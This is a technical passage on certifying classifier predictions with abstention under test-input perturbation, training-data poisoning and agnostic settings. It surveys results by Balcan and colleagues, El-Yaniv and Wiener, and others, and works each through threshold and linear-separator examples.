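The true label bound omits η₂, and the incentive-aware bound is 1 − (η₁ + η₂ + 2‖μ‖) − Õ(√d·ε). As in the case without an attack, a small change to the proof replaces the ‖μ‖ term with one that shrinks to zero as the sample grows. For ‖μ‖ = 0.3, η₁ = 0.05 and η₂ = 0.06, the published stability bound can't exceed 18 per cent, while the improved one tends to 78 per cent. The attack still lowers the bounds, because the adversary chooses the direction of each move separately.

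### Comparison with robust error rates

According to Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022), much of the work on provable guarantees for learning under attack, including papers by Attias, Montasser and others, has dealt with attacks on test inputs. Adversarially robust PAC learning usually bounds the robust error rate, the average stability loss over original inputs. The classifier always answers, and the bound limits how often an adversary can make it wrong.

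If moves can change the true label, there may be no classifier with a low robust error rate. Suppose originals are uniform on [0,1], the target's threshold is 0.43 and the adversary can move inputs by up to 0.05. An original at 0.40 is negative and one at 0.50 is positive, but the adversary can move both to 0.45, where any label is wrong for one of them. The same is true of every negative original from 0.33 to 0.43 and the positive one 0.10 above it, so every classifier has a robust error rate of at least 10 per cent. Guaranteeing a small robust error therefore requires assuming that some rule in H withstands every permitted attack. Without that assumption, only an agnostic guarantee is possible.

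The reliable learner doesn't need that assumption, but it leaves more inputs without a useful certificate. Even if it had the target's exact threshold, only 78 per cent of originals would keep a radius of 0.06 under the stability loss, while a classifier with that threshold would label 90 per cent correctly. The difference comes from inputs such as an original at 0.51 that the adversary has moved to 0.46. The classifier correctly labels it positive. But an input at 0.46 could also have come from 0.41, where the correct label is negative, so the reliable learner can't certify the original's label against a move of 0.05.

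A bound on the robust error also applies only to the distribution of original inputs and the attack strength for which it was proved. A reliability radius doesn't require the user to choose an attack strength before training. If the user later learns that attackers can move inputs by 0.08 instead of 0.05, they can keep only the past predictions with a radius above 0.08.

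## Certifying predictions after training data have been poisoned

A reliability radius accounts for an adversary who moves test inputs, but it is valid only if the training data are accurate, because a single false label can remove the target from the version space. Balcan and colleagues (2022) therefore replace the version space with a larger set containing every rule that makes few enough errors on the sample for an adversary to have caused them all.

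The clean sample S contains m examples labeled by the target. An adversary who knows S, the learner and the test input x replaces up to ηm of the examples with any inputs and labels, producing a corrupted sample S′. The learner receives only S′ and x, and returns a label y and a level η. The label must be correct whatever the clean sample was and whichever target in H labeled it, provided that the adversary changed at most ηm examples to produce S′. The adversary may also corrupt the sample differently for each test input, as could happen if the learner retrained before every prediction.

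In older theory, such as the 2002 "nasty noise" model of Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, the adversary had the same power over the sample but only wanted to raise the overall error rate. A loan applicant who wants one approval, or a company that wants good predictions for its own product, has a narrower aim. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, used certificates of stability to study such targeted attacks. They also attacked several standard classifiers on real datasets and found that the more accurate ones, such as convolutional neural networks, were more vulnerable. Dropout and L2 regularization, two common ways to reduce overfitting, did not help.

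### Forcing each label in turn

For a test input x, the learner calculates two error rates on the sample it received:

- ε₀, the lowest error rate of any rule in H that labels x negative;
- ε₁, the lowest error rate of any rule in H that labels x positive.

It returns the label with the lower error rate and certifies it at level

$$\max\{\varepsilon_0,\varepsilon_1\}-\frac1m .$$

If the two error rates are equal, it abstains.

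An ERM oracle can find the lowest-error rule for each label of x. To force a label y, the learner adds m+1 copies of x labeled y to the sample. A rule that gives x the other label then makes at least m+1 errors, while a rule that labels x as y makes at most m. The oracle therefore returns a rule that labels x as y and makes as few errors as possible on the original m examples.

The certificate is correct because the target makes no errors on the clean sample, and so at most ηm errors on the corrupted one. If every rule that gives x the other label makes more than ηm errors, the target can't be one of them.

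In the running example, some threshold fits all 100 examples and labels 0.60 positive. Any threshold that labels 0.60 negative mislabels the twelve positive examples from 0.46 to 0.60. The lowest error rate is therefore 0 for a positive label and 0.12 for a negative one, so the learner certifies a positive label at level 0.11, or against 11 altered examples. At 0.45 both error rates are zero, so the learner abstains.

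The user doesn't have to fix a corruption budget before training. If an investigation later shows that eight of the examples came from fake accounts, the certificate for 0.60 still holds, and the user can discard every certificate at a level below 0.08. The lower of the two error rates also gives a minimum number of altered examples. If it is 0.03, every rule in H makes at least three errors on the sample, so under realizability somebody must have altered at least three examples.

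Blum and Saless point out that the learner must abstain on x if H is so flexible that, for each possible label of x, some rule in H assigns that label and fits the whole sample.

### How much an adversary can take away

The level of 0.11 applies to the sample the learner received and does not measure how easily an adversary could have lowered that level. Suppose the 100 examples are clean, and the adversary relabels the positive examples nearest to 0.60. Each false label adds one error to the best rule that gives a positive answer and removes one from the best rule that gives a negative answer. The gap between their error counts therefore narrows by two, as the margin does in partition-and-vote certificates. After five false labels, the counts are 5 and 7, and the learner still certifies a positive label against six altered examples. After six, the counts are 6 and 6, and the learner abstains.

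Balcan and colleagues define the η-robustly-reliable region of a learner as the inputs that it certifies at level η or higher whatever an adversary with budget η does to the clean sample. Let B_S(h*, r) be the set of rules in H that disagree with the target on at most a fraction r of the inputs in S. For the learner that forces each label in turn, Balcan and colleagues prove that the region is exactly

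$$\mathrm{Agree}\big(B_S(h^*,2\eta)\big),$$

the inputs on which all the rules in that set agree, and that no learner with valid certificates can have a larger one.

The learner certifies every x in the agreement region, whatever sample S′ the adversary produces. S and S′ differ in at most ηm examples, so a rule with at most ηm errors on S′ makes at most 2ηm errors on S. Since S has the target's labels, that rule belongs to B_S(h*, 2η) and gives x the target's label. Every rule that gives x the other label therefore makes more than ηm errors on S′, and the learner certifies the target's label at level η or higher.

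For the converse, suppose that some rule h′ in B_S(h*, 2η) gives x a different label from the target. The two rules disagree on at most 2ηm examples in S. The adversary changes the labels of half of these to match h′ and leaves the other half alone. The resulting sample is at most ηm alterations away from S. It is also at most ηm alterations away from a sample with the same inputs and all its labels from h′. If h′ were the target, an adversary with the same budget could have produced exactly the same corrupted sample. Whichever label the learner certified at level η, the certificate would be false for one of the two targets, so the learner can't issue one. (If the number of disagreements is odd, one half is larger by one example, and the argument still works as long as ηm is a whole number.)

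When η = 0, this reduces to the earlier argument that a reliable learner must abstain wherever two consistent rules disagree. In the running example, any rule that labels 0.60 negative disagrees with the target on at least 12 examples. So 0.60 is in the region as long as 2ηm is less than 12, which allows up to five alterations.

Accepting a small chance of false certificates increases coverage little. Suppose a learner's certificates have to be valid only with probability 1−γ over the clean sample. If the sample is large enough, the learner's average coverage is at most 2γ + δ above the probability of the agreement region for a slightly smaller radius, 2η − ε.

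Poisoning can also cause the collapse in coverage that very short intervals caused on clean data. Suppose H is the class of intervals and the target is the interval from 0.50 to 0.60, which contains ten of 100 uniform training inputs. On clean data the learner would answer about 96 per cent of uniform inputs. But a rule that labels as positive only a tiny interval around some unseen point disagrees with the target on just those ten examples. An adversary who relabels five of them can prevent the learner from certifying any unseen input the adversary chooses against five alterations.

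### What poisoning costs in coverage

When the clean sample consists of random draws from a distribution D, a large enough sample makes every rule in B_S(h*, 2η) disagree with the target on at most a fraction 2η + ε of D. The disagreement coefficient θ then gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

$$\text{coverage}\ \ge\ 1-\theta\,(2\eta+\varepsilon).$$

Balcan and colleagues work this out for linear separators through the centre of a ball, with uniform inputs. In nine dimensions, θ is at most π√9, or about 9.42. If 1 per cent of the examples are poisoned and ε is 0.1 per cent, then 2η + ε is 2.1 per cent. The learner therefore abstains on at most 19.8 per cent of inputs, so coverage is at least 80 per cent. An exact calculation of the agreement region gives a coverage of 85.6 per cent.

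More data reduces ε but not η, so even an unlimited sample would raise the bound only from 80.2 to 81.2 per cent. If 5 per cent of the examples are poisoned, the bound falls to about 5 per cent and the exact figure to about 38 per cent. If 1 per cent are poisoned and the data have 100 dimensions, the bound is 34 per cent.

The sample size in the basic theorem is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², where d is the VC dimension. For the nine-dimensional example with δ = 0.05, that is about 12 million examples, ignoring the constant. In the part of their paper on active learning, Balcan and colleagues use a sharper inequality, which requires a sample of order

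$$\frac{\eta+\varepsilon}{\varepsilon^2}\left(d\log\frac1\varepsilon+\log\frac1\delta\right).$$

This also applies when the learner has all the labels. It gives about 720,000 examples, again ignoring the constant. Without poisoning, it falls to the usual 1/ε rate.

Against the same adversary, a learner that always answers makes errors instead of abstaining. Gao and colleagues had shown that such a learner's error can shrink to zero as the sample grows only if the altered fraction also shrinks to zero. For a fixed altered fraction η, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) showed in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* that, under realizability, the lowest error rate a learner can guarantee for every distribution is of order dη. Their learner can also certify that most of its predictions are stable against about ηm alterations, but not that any particular prediction is correct.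 Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) prove in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that if the clean data are noisy, the excess error grows as √(dη), up to logarithmic factors.

In the interval example, five false labels are enough to prevent the reliable learner from certifying any unseen input at that level, yet answering "negative" everywhere would be wrong on only 10 per cent of inputs. The comparison between abstentions and errors is less one-sided for linear separators on the ball, because the loss of coverage grows with √d·η and the worst-case error rate with dη. These two rates aren't directly comparable, though, since the first applies to one favourable distribution and the second has to hold for all distributions.

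### A polynomial-time learner for linear separators

Usually no rule fits a poisoned sample perfectly, so for linear classifiers the ERM oracle must solve the same NP-hard problem as in Rejectron. Balcan and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming an isotropic log-concave distribution of inputs and a weaker adversary.

The weaker adversary follows the malicious noise model, which Valiant introduced in 1985. The adversary controls each training example independently with probability η, and the others remain random draws from D. So the adversary can insert false examples but can't choose which clean ones to remove.

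The learner adapts an algorithm that Awasthi, Balcan and Long designed to keep the overall error rate low. It starts with a separator at an angle of less than 90 degrees to the target and improves it in rounds:

1. Collect the training examples in a narrow band around the current boundary.
2. Give each example a weight between 0 and 1. The total weight must stay close to the number of examples, and the weighted inputs must not spread too far in any direction close to the one perpendicular to the current boundary. Clean inputs satisfy this limit with high probability, so false examples far enough out to distort the boundary lose weight.
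3. Rotate the boundary by a limited angle to minimize a weighted penalty for examples that are on the wrong side or only just on the right side.
4. Narrow the band and repeat.

Each round reduces the error rate by a constant factor, until it is of order η. The original algorithm used a random sample of the examples in step 3. Balcan and colleagues use all the examples in the band instead, because the certificates must withstand every possible attack, including one that exploits the sampling. This takes more labels, but the number remains polynomial.

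Let w be the unit vector perpendicular to the final boundary. With probability at least 1−δ, the angle between w and the target's vector is at most C₁η, where C₁ is a constant. Rotating w by that angle changes ⟨w, x⟩ by at most C₁η‖x‖. The learner can therefore certify every input that satisfies both

$$\lVert x\rVert<\alpha\sqrt d\qquad\text{and}\qquad |\langle w,x\rangle|\ge C_1\alpha\eta\sqrt d ,$$

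because the target's boundary can't be on the other side of such an input. The proof sets α to ln(1/(√d·η)).

As in the proofs for distribution shift, the uncertified inputs lie either far from the origin or in a band around the target's boundary. Those at distance α√d or more from the origin have probability at most e^(1−α), which equals e·√d·η. The others lie within 2C₁αη√d of the boundary, whatever the adversary does, and have probability at most 4C₁αη√d. Together, the uncertified inputs have probability of order √d·η, up to logarithmic factors.

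If C₁ were 1, the calculation for nine dimensions would guarantee coverage of about 92 per cent with 0.1 per cent of the data poisoned, and about 50 per cent with 1 per cent poisoned. But Balcan and colleagues don't give a value for C₁, and a user who sets it too low will get false certificates. These certificates also require a log-concave input distribution and can fail with probability δ, while the learner that forces each label has neither of these two limitations.

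The limit on what any learner can certify is also higher under the weaker adversary, because the radius falls from 2η to η/(1−η). To make the target indistinguishable from another rule h′, the adversary needs an oppositely labelled copy of every clean example on which the two rules disagree. If they disagree on a fraction r of D, these clean examples make up about r(1−η) of the sample. The adversary controls a fraction η of the sample, so it has enough false examples when r is at most η/(1−η). With 1 per cent poisoned in nine dimensions, large samples and uniform inputs, this limits coverage to about 93 per cent, compared with about 86 per cent under the stronger adversary.

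Gao and colleagues had found the same dependence on dimension for stability certificates when inputs are spread uniformly over directions. They showed that learning is possible only if the number of altered examples is small compared with m/√d. Balcan and colleagues certify correctness, for many more distributions and in polynomial time.

### Requesting fewer labels

Labels are expensive in some applications, such as when only a few experts can translate a rare language, so an active learner requests labels for only some of the inputs in a pool of m. An adversary that has altered up to ηm examples in the pool may have put false labels on the ones the learner will choose, so in the worst case the first ηm labels it requests are all false.

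In a simple method from Balcan and colleagues, the learner goes through the pool in order and keeps every rule that has made at most ηm errors on the labels requested so far. As in active learning on clean data, it requests an input's label only if the remaining rules disagree about it. At the end, it certifies at level η every input on which the remaining rules agree.

The target makes at most ηm errors on the pool, so the learner never discards it. If another rule also remains at the end, the learner has requested a label for every pool input on which that rule disagrees with the target, because it had not discarded either rule when it reached that input. The labels it skipped could not have distinguished the two rules. The certified region therefore still contains Agree(B_S(h*, 2η)), the same guarantee as if the learner had requested every label in the pool.

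With high probability, the number of requests is of order

$$\theta\,(\eta m+d),$$

up to logarithmic factors. For thresholds, we can calculate the average directly. Take a pool of 10,000 uniform inputs and a budget of ten altered examples. If the pool is clean, the learner requests a label only when at most ten earlier inputs lie between the new input and the true threshold, which happens about 156 times on average. An attack can raise the average to at most about 280. With a budget of 100 altered examples, the limit is about 1,800, so the method saves the most when η is small.

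With a second method, the number of labels needed doesn't grow with the pool. This method assumes the adversary can't foresee the learner's random choices. The learner samples from the pool at random and runs an active learning algorithm for noisy data, which returns a rule ĥ with an error rate of at most η + ε on the pool. The target's error rate there is at most η, so ĥ and the target disagree on at most 2η + ε of the pool. The learner then certifies the inputs on which all rules within that distance of ĥ agree, which requires no more labels.

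This method guarantees less coverage, because the radius 2η becomes 5η. In the nine-dimensional example with 1 per cent of the data poisoned, the guaranteed coverage falls from 80 to 50 per cent. The certificates can also fail with probability δ. If the pool is only as large as the first method needs, both methods use about the same number of labels, so this one is worth considering only for larger pools.

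### Forcing the learner to abstain

An adversary within its budget can't cause a false certificate, but it can make the learner abstain on inputs it would otherwise have certified. If a mail filter delivers every message it can't classify, a spammer can get spam delivered by causing the filter to abstain.

The 2η theorem identifies the inputs exposed to this attack, but applying it requires the clean sample and the target, which the user doesn't have. Balcan and colleagues give a test that uses only the corrupted sample. A rule that disagrees with the target on at most 2ηm clean examples makes at most 3ηm errors on the corrupted sample. So if all rules with at most 3ηm errors agree about x, an adversary with budget η can't prevent the learner from certifying x at level η, even by switching to a different attack.

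In practice, the user can check whether the level of a certificate is at least 3η. The level for 0.60 is 0.11, so that input is safe from forced abstention if the adversary can alter at most three examples. Three different limits now apply to the same prediction:

| Guarantee for the input 0.60 | Largest number of altered examples |
|---|---|
| The certified positive label is correct | 11 |
| The adversary can't prevent a certificate at this level, if the 100 examples are clean | 5 |
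| The adversary can't prevent a certificate at this level, even if some of the 100 examples are already false | 3 |

Before deploying the learner, a user can estimate what share of inputs is safe by running the test on fresh unlabelled ones. The estimate is conservative. In the nine-dimensional example, at least 80 per cent of inputs are safe, but the same bound guarantees only that the test will recognize at least 71 per cent if nobody has altered the sample, and 61 per cent if the adversary has already used its whole budget.

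Balcan and colleagues suggest using such estimates in federated learning, where many processors each hold part of the training data. An adversary may control processors that together hold a fraction η of the data, and may be able to restart training at will. If too many inputs are exposed, the operator can secure more processors or collect more data. When the sample is already large, more data helps only if it reduces the adversary's share.

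An adversary who can also move test inputs can push them towards the boundary, where fewer false labels are enough to produce a tie. Moving an input from 0.60 to 0.46 reduces its certificate's level from 0.11 to zero, so a single altered example would invalidate it. The 2022 paper leaves open how often an adversary could force abstentions by moving test inputs. The 2023 paper uses the safely-reliable region to answer that question for clean training data.

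## When no rule in the class is perfect

All the certificates so far depend on realizability. In the running example, suppose only inputs from 0.46 to 0.80 are truly positive and the training inputs stop at 0.70. The target is then not a threshold rule, but up to 0.70 it gives the same labels as the threshold 0.46. Some thresholds therefore fit the whole sample, and the learner wrongly certifies 0.90 as positive. More training data from the same range would not expose the mistake.

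The learner's other figures don't indicate a problem at 0.90. Under the stability loss, the reliability radius is 0.44 there, compared with 0.14 at 0.60. A negative label at 0.90 would contradict every positive example in the sample, so the learner also certifies 0.90 against more poisoning than it does any input below 0.70, except those that are also above every positive example. If the training inputs had been uniform on [0,1], about 20 of the 100 would have been negatives above 0.80, and no threshold would have fitted all 100.

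Without a shift, false certificates of this kind are rare. A certified label is one given by some rule in H that fits the whole sample, and PAC bounds limit the error rate of every such rule, even if the target is not in H. For example, with 10,000 examples, a standard bound guarantees with 95 per cent confidence that any threshold that fits them all errs on at most 0.4 per cent of inputs from the training distribution. The guarantee no longer holds when test inputs come from a different distribution.

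### Certifying agreement with every good rule

If no rule in H fits even the clean data, the learner has no target to match. In their 2022 paper, Balcan and colleagues replace the target with all the rules in H whose error rate on the clean sample is at most ν (the Greek letter nu), a tolerance that the user supplies. Suppose a ν-tolerably reliable learner receives the sample S′ and returns a label y for the input x at level η. Then, for every clean sample S that differs from S′ in at most ηm examples and every rule h in H,

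$$\mathrm{err}_S(h)\le\nu\ \Longrightarrow\ y=h(x).$$

When ν = 0, this definition is the same as the earlier one. The false certificate at 0.90 meets the new definition because every threshold that fits the training data labels 0.90 positive. The certificate is now a statement about the rules in H rather than the true label.

The learner can again use forced-label ERM to find ε₀ and ε₁, the lowest error rates on S′ of rules that label x negative and positive. A rule with at most νm errors on the clean sample makes at most (η + ν)m errors on the corrupted one. The learner therefore returns the label with the lower error rate at level

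$$\max\{\varepsilon_0,\varepsilon_1\}-\frac1m-\nu ,$$

and abstains if this is negative or the two error rates are equal. For the input 0.60, a tolerance of ν = 0.05 lowers the certified level from 0.11 to 0.06, or from eleven altered examples to six.

### The largest region any learner can certify

Let H_r(S) be the set of rules in H with an error rate of at most r on S. Balcan and colleagues prove that an adversary with budget η can't prevent the learner from certifying x at level η, provided that x lies in

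$$\mathrm{Agree}\big(H_{2\eta+\nu}(S)\big),$$

and that no ν-tolerably reliable learner can guarantee more. The learner achieves this because a rule with at most (η + ν)m errors on the corrupted sample makes at most (2η + ν)m errors on the clean one. If all such rules agree about x, the learner can certify it whatever the adversary did.

The converse adapts the earlier argument about two possible targets. Suppose that two rules, each with at most (2η + ν)m errors on S, disagree about x, and let h* be a rule with at most νm errors on S. At least one of the two rules, h₁, labels x differently from h*. The adversary picks 2ηm examples on which h₁ is wrong and h* is right, or all of them if there are fewer, and flips half of their labels. The clean sample could then be either S or the sample with all the chosen labels flipped, on which h₁ makes at most νm errors. A label for x certified at level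 η would have to match both h* and h₁, which is impossible because they disagree about x.

In the running example, every threshold that labels 0.60 negative makes at least 12 errors. If the 100 examples are clean and ν = 0.05, the input stays in the region as long as 2ηm + 5 is less than 12, which allows up to three altered examples, compared with five when ν = 0.

Tolerating errors in the rules can reduce coverage as much as poisoning does. Two rules that each err on at most 5 per cent of examples can disagree on up to 10 per cent of them. A corruption budget of 5 per cent produces the same radius when some rule is perfect. For the linear separators in nine dimensions from the section on poisoning, a radius of 10 per cent guarantees coverage of only about 38 per cent, even if nobody has altered the data.

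These definitions refer to errors on the sample. Balcan and colleagues also consider the best rule on the distribution D that generates the data, whose error rate there is ν*. Its error rate on a random sample may be somewhat higher, so they run the learner with a tolerance of 2ν*. With a sample of order (d + ln(1/γ))/ν*², the certified labels match the best rule on D with probability at least 1−γ, and average coverage at level η is at least

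$$(1-2\gamma)\,\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[x\in\mathrm{Agree}(H_{2\eta+3\nu^*}(D))\big].$$

For perturbed test inputs and clean training data, the 2023 paper by Balcan and colleagues proves a similar result under the constrained adversary loss, where the adversary can't change an input's label. The learner can certify exactly the inputs in Agree(H_ν(S)), all with an unlimited radius. This holds even if the rules disagree about which moves preserve a label. If all the good rules label the moved input z positive, then any of them under which the move preserved the label also labels the original input positive.

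The same reasoning gives a radius under the stability loss, although the theorem doesn't cover that case. Every good rule must give the same label to every input within the radius. Suppose the twelve positives from 0.46 to 0.60 are evenly spaced. With ν = 0.05, thresholds may misclassify the first five, so the disagreement region extends to the sixth, at about 0.52. The radius at 0.60 falls from 0.14 to about 0.08.

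### Why a certified label can still be wrong

Suppose the true rule turns negative above 0.90, so the five examples there in the running sample are all negative. The best thresholds still lie between 0.40 and 0.46, and each makes five errors. With ν = 0.05, the learner certifies 0.95 as positive, although the five nearest training examples may all be negative. The certificate is valid because all thresholds with an error rate of at most 5 per cent label 0.95 positive. They are all wrong there because a threshold rule can't turn negative again after turning positive.

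Under realizability, a shift in the test inputs can only reduce coverage, but here it can also make a much larger share of the certificates wrong. A rule that errs on 5 per cent of training inputs may err on all the test inputs. If the test inputs are uniform on [0.90, 1], the learner certifies all of them as positive, and all of those labels are wrong.

The user also has to choose the tolerance ν. In this sample, 0.04 is too low, because no threshold qualifies and the guarantee is vacuous. A tolerance of 0.05 is ideal, because the learner then abstains only between 0.40 and 0.46. At 0.10, thresholds with five more errors also qualify, so the learner abstains on a wider interval.

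Balcan and colleagues assume that ν is given, but the user can derive a safe value from the received sample and a corruption budget. Suppose the ERM rule makes five errors on the received sample and the adversary altered at most five examples. The ERM rule then makes at most ten errors on the clean sample, and so does the best rule on that sample. The best rule therefore makes at most 15 errors on the received sample. Any threshold that labels 0.60 negative makes at least 17, so the best rule must label 0.60 positive. The user can thus certify that a positive prediction agrees with the best rule, even if five examples were altered, without knowing the best rule's error rate.

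### Comparison with the agnostic promise

Agnostic learning promises an average error rate close to that of the best rule in H. A ν-tolerably reliable learner makes a promise about each certified input:

| | Agnostic learning | ν-tolerable reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of comparison | The best rule in H on the distribution | Every rule in H with error at most ν on the clean sample |
| What has to match | The error rate, to within ε | The label of each certified input |
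| Inputs answered | All | Those on which the good rules agree |
| Unlucky training sample | The promise can fail with probability δ | Labels still match the rules that do well on the sample, which may differ from the best on the distribution |
| Altered training examples | Not covered by the basic guarantee | Covered up to the certified level |
| Shifted test inputs | The error bound no longer applies | Labels still match the good rules, which may now be wrong |
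| Required in advance | No knowledge of the best error rate | A value of ν that at least one rule meets |

The per-input guarantee also limits the average error on the training distribution. Whenever a certified label is wrong, every good rule is wrong too, so if one of these rules errs on 5 per cent of inputs, the learner gives wrong certified labels on at most 5 per cent. But the rule's errors may all fall on inputs the learner answers. If coverage is 50 per cent, up to 10 per cent of the learner's answers can be wrong, which is twice the rule's own error rate. Agreement among the good rules shows that the data determine what the best rule predicts, but this agreement can be strongest on inputs where all the rules are wrong.

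### Letting the sample size set the tolerance

El-Yaniv and Wiener, in *Agnostic Selective Classification* (2011), studied the case of random samples without poisoning. The user doesn't have to supply ν, because their learner keeps every rule whose training error is within a margin s of the ERM rule's. It answers where all the remaining rules agree. For a class of VC dimension d, the margin is

$$s=4\sqrt{\frac{2\left(d\ln\frac{2em}{d}+\ln\frac{8}{\delta}\right)}{m}} .$$

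This margin is large enough to keep h*, the rule with the lowest error rate on the distribution. With high probability, the training error of h* is at most s/2 above its true error rate, and the ERM rule's training error is at most s/2 below its true error rate. Since the true error rate of h* is no higher than the ERM rule's, its training error can exceed the ERM rule's by at most s. When h* is kept, the learner gives the same label as h* on every input it answers.

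*Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2015) calls this property pointwise competitiveness. The 2011 paper required only weak optimality, which means that the learner's error rate on the inputs it answers is no higher than that of h*. Even a pointwise-competitive learner may not use the best rule for those inputs, since another rule in H might do better on them than h*.

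If random label noise is the only departure from realizability, matching h* does mean matching the truth. Suppose the target is a threshold and each training label is flipped independently with probability 10 per cent. The target is still the best threshold, so with high probability every answer matches the noise-free label.

To bound coverage, El-Yaniv and Wiener need rules that are almost as accurate as h* to resemble it. They assume that, for some constants B ≥ 1 and 0 < β ≤ 1, every rule h in H satisfies

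$$\Pr[h(x)\neq h^*(x)]\ \le\ B\,\big(\mathrm{err}(h)-\mathrm{err}(h^*)\big)^{\beta}.$$

With probability at least 1−δ, coverage is then at least 1 − Bθ(2s)^β, where θ is the disagreement coefficient. With 10 per cent label noise, a rule that disagrees with the target on a fraction r of inputs has an error rate 0.8r above the target's, so β is 1 and B is 1.25. For thresholds and δ = 0.05, a million examples guarantee coverage of 87 per cent. With 100 examples, the margin s is about 1.9, so the learner never eliminates a rule and always abstains.

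More data eventually overcomes random noise. The margin shrinks roughly as 1/√m, so coverage approaches 100 per cent whenever θ is finite. If an adversary chooses which 10 per cent of the labels to alter, coverage for thresholds stays at about 60 per cent of uniform inputs, however large the sample. Wiener and El-Yaniv also prove that, if the condition on B and β holds, coverage approaches 100 per cent for linear classifiers when the inputs come from a finite mixture of Gaussians, and for axis-aligned rectangles when the coordinates are independent.

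*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) points out that agnostic active learning also drops rules that do clearly worse than the best one. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv show that a small disagreement coefficient is necessary for high coverage as well as helpful. If a pointwise-competitive learner's abstention rate falls as 1/m, up to logarithmic factors, the coefficient can grow only logarithmically with 1/r over the corresponding range of radii.

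To decide on a single input, the learner again uses forced-label ERM. El-Yaniv and Wiener call the difference between the lowest error rates under the two forced labels the disbelief index. The learner answers only if the index exceeds s. A user can also rank inputs by their index and reject the lowest ones first until the error rate on labelled test data is acceptable.

El-Yaniv and Wiener tested this ranking on six medical datasets, with 100 training and 200 test examples drawn at random 500 times. Exact ERM is too slow for noisy data, so they approximated it with support vector machines, which look for a linear boundary with a wide margin. To reduce random variation, they took the median index over 11 resampled training sets. The ranking beat the usual method, which rejects inputs close to the boundary, on five datasets and tied on the sixth. On the Pima diabetes data, the ranking's error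 rate fell steadily to zero as more inputs were rejected, while the usual method's never fell below 8 per cent. The experiments support the ranking as a heuristic but do not test the proven guarantee, because the learner that has it would have abstained on every input with only 100 training examples.

### Making one kind of error rare

The closure algorithm needs realizability, the assumption that some rule in the class is perfect, to avoid false positives. *Reliable Agnostic Learning* (Kalai, Kanade and Mansour, 2009) shows how to keep one kind of mistake rare without this assumption.

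The oracle in the Slice-and-Dice algorithm for PQ learning is a learner of this kind. In the version that *Distribution-independent Reliable Learning* (2014) calls positive reliable, the false positive rate must be at most ε, and the false negative rate must be at most ε above that of the best rule in H with no false positives. H must include the rule that labels everything negative, so that at least one rule has no false positives.

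Kalai and colleagues use the example of a spam filter, with spam as the positive label. Suppose each email has a score between 0 and 1, legitimate emails all score below 0.46, and spam can have any score. No threshold is perfect, because some spam scores in the same range as legitimate email. The best threshold without false positives is 0.46. If 30 per cent of all emails are spam that scores below 0.46, the learner may miss spam that makes up to 30 per cent plus ε of all emails, and may flag legitimate emails at a rate of at most ε.

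This guarantee is fragile because it compares the learner with a rule that has no false positives. If one legitimate email in 10,000 scores 0.99, the only thresholds without false positives are above 0.99, and they miss nearly all the spam. A learner that also misses nearly all the spam then meets both conditions, even though a threshold of 0.46 would wrongly flag only 0.01 per cent of emails.

Fully reliable learning keeps both kinds of error below ε and lets the learner answer "unknown". The learner is compared with the error-free classifier that answers "unknown" least often. Such a learner can combine a rule that has almost no false positives with one that has almost no false negatives, and answer only where they agree. Suppose training inputs are uniform on [0,1] and those from 0.46 to 0.80 are positive. The only threshold rule without false positives labels everything negative, while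 the threshold 0.46 gives no false negatives. The two rules agree below 0.46, so the combined classifier correctly answers "negative" on 46 per cent of inputs and "unknown" on the rest. A ν-tolerably reliable learner with ν = 0.20 would instead certify incorrect positive labels above 0.80.

Fully reliable learning limits errors against the actual labels, while a certificate of agreement with good rules does not. But this limit is an average over the training distribution and is not guaranteed to hold under an arbitrary shift. If every label can be wrong with some probability, only a classifier that always answers "unknown" avoids errors completely, so the guarantee no longer requires any coverage.

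### Efficient algorithms for Gaussian inputs

One-sided reliability can be much easier to compute than an agnostic guarantee. The 2009 paper gave an algorithm that learns DNF formulas with almost no false positives if it can obtain the labels of inputs it chooses. It also gave an algorithm that achieves full reliability for linear classifiers from random examples. Both algorithms assume particular input distributions.

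For linear classifiers with Gaussian inputs in d dimensions, *Reliable Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2024) gives an algorithm whose sample size and running time grow as

$$d^{\,O(\log\min\{1/\alpha,\,1/\varepsilon\})},$$

multiplied by a factor that doesn't depend on d. Here α is the probability of the rarer label under the best one-sided rule. For ordinary agnostic learning, the exponent is of order 1/ε² for any statistical query algorithm, meaning one that uses the data only to estimate averages, as most known methods do. At ε = 0.05, ignoring constants, the exponents are about 3 and 400.

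*Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) extends this to combinations of k linear classifiers. Its positive reliable learner handles unions, such as a filter that flags an email when any of k linear scores is too high. Inputs no longer have to be Gaussian, but any event that is rare under a Gaussian must also be rare under the input distribution. A Gaussian with a shifted mean qualifies, although a larger shift makes the algorithm slower.

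The method relies on one of the two labels being trustworthy. If a rule flags no legitimate emails, they are all on its unflagged side, while spam may be on either side. The learner can therefore treat the legitimate emails as correct examples of the unflagged side. It has no trustworthy examples of the flagged side, so it has to find the boundary from the legitimate emails and its knowledge of the Gaussian.

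To do this, the algorithm divides the space into thin regions. In each region, it checks whether the legitimate emails have nearly the same moments as a Gaussian along the directions the region doesn't restrict. If enough moments match, hardly any of the region can belong to the flagged side, because removing a substantial part would have changed the moments. If a moment differs, the algorithm divides the region further along the direction where it differs.

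For a fixed degree of similarity to the Gaussian, the exponent of d is of order log(k/ε). The remaining factor has the form exp(m^{O(m)}), where m is also of order log(k/ε). With k = 10, ε = 0.01 and every hidden constant set to 1, this factor alone has over 270,000 digits, so the result has no practical use yet.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also show that the small exponent doesn't hold for learning under distribution shift. For intersections of two linear classifiers with Gaussian training inputs and arbitrary test inputs, any statistical query algorithm for PQ or TDS learning needs an exponent of order 1/ε², even when the target is in the class and all the labels are correct.

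## Very flexible classes and the cost of each certificate

A big enough neural network can fit every possible labelling of a large sample, whereas thresholds, intervals and linear separators can fit only some. Suppose H contains every possible rule, and take any rule that fits the whole training sample. Changing its label at a single new input x gives another rule that also fits the sample, so H contains two perfect fits that label x differently. The two-label test therefore abstains on every input outside the sample, however large the sample is.

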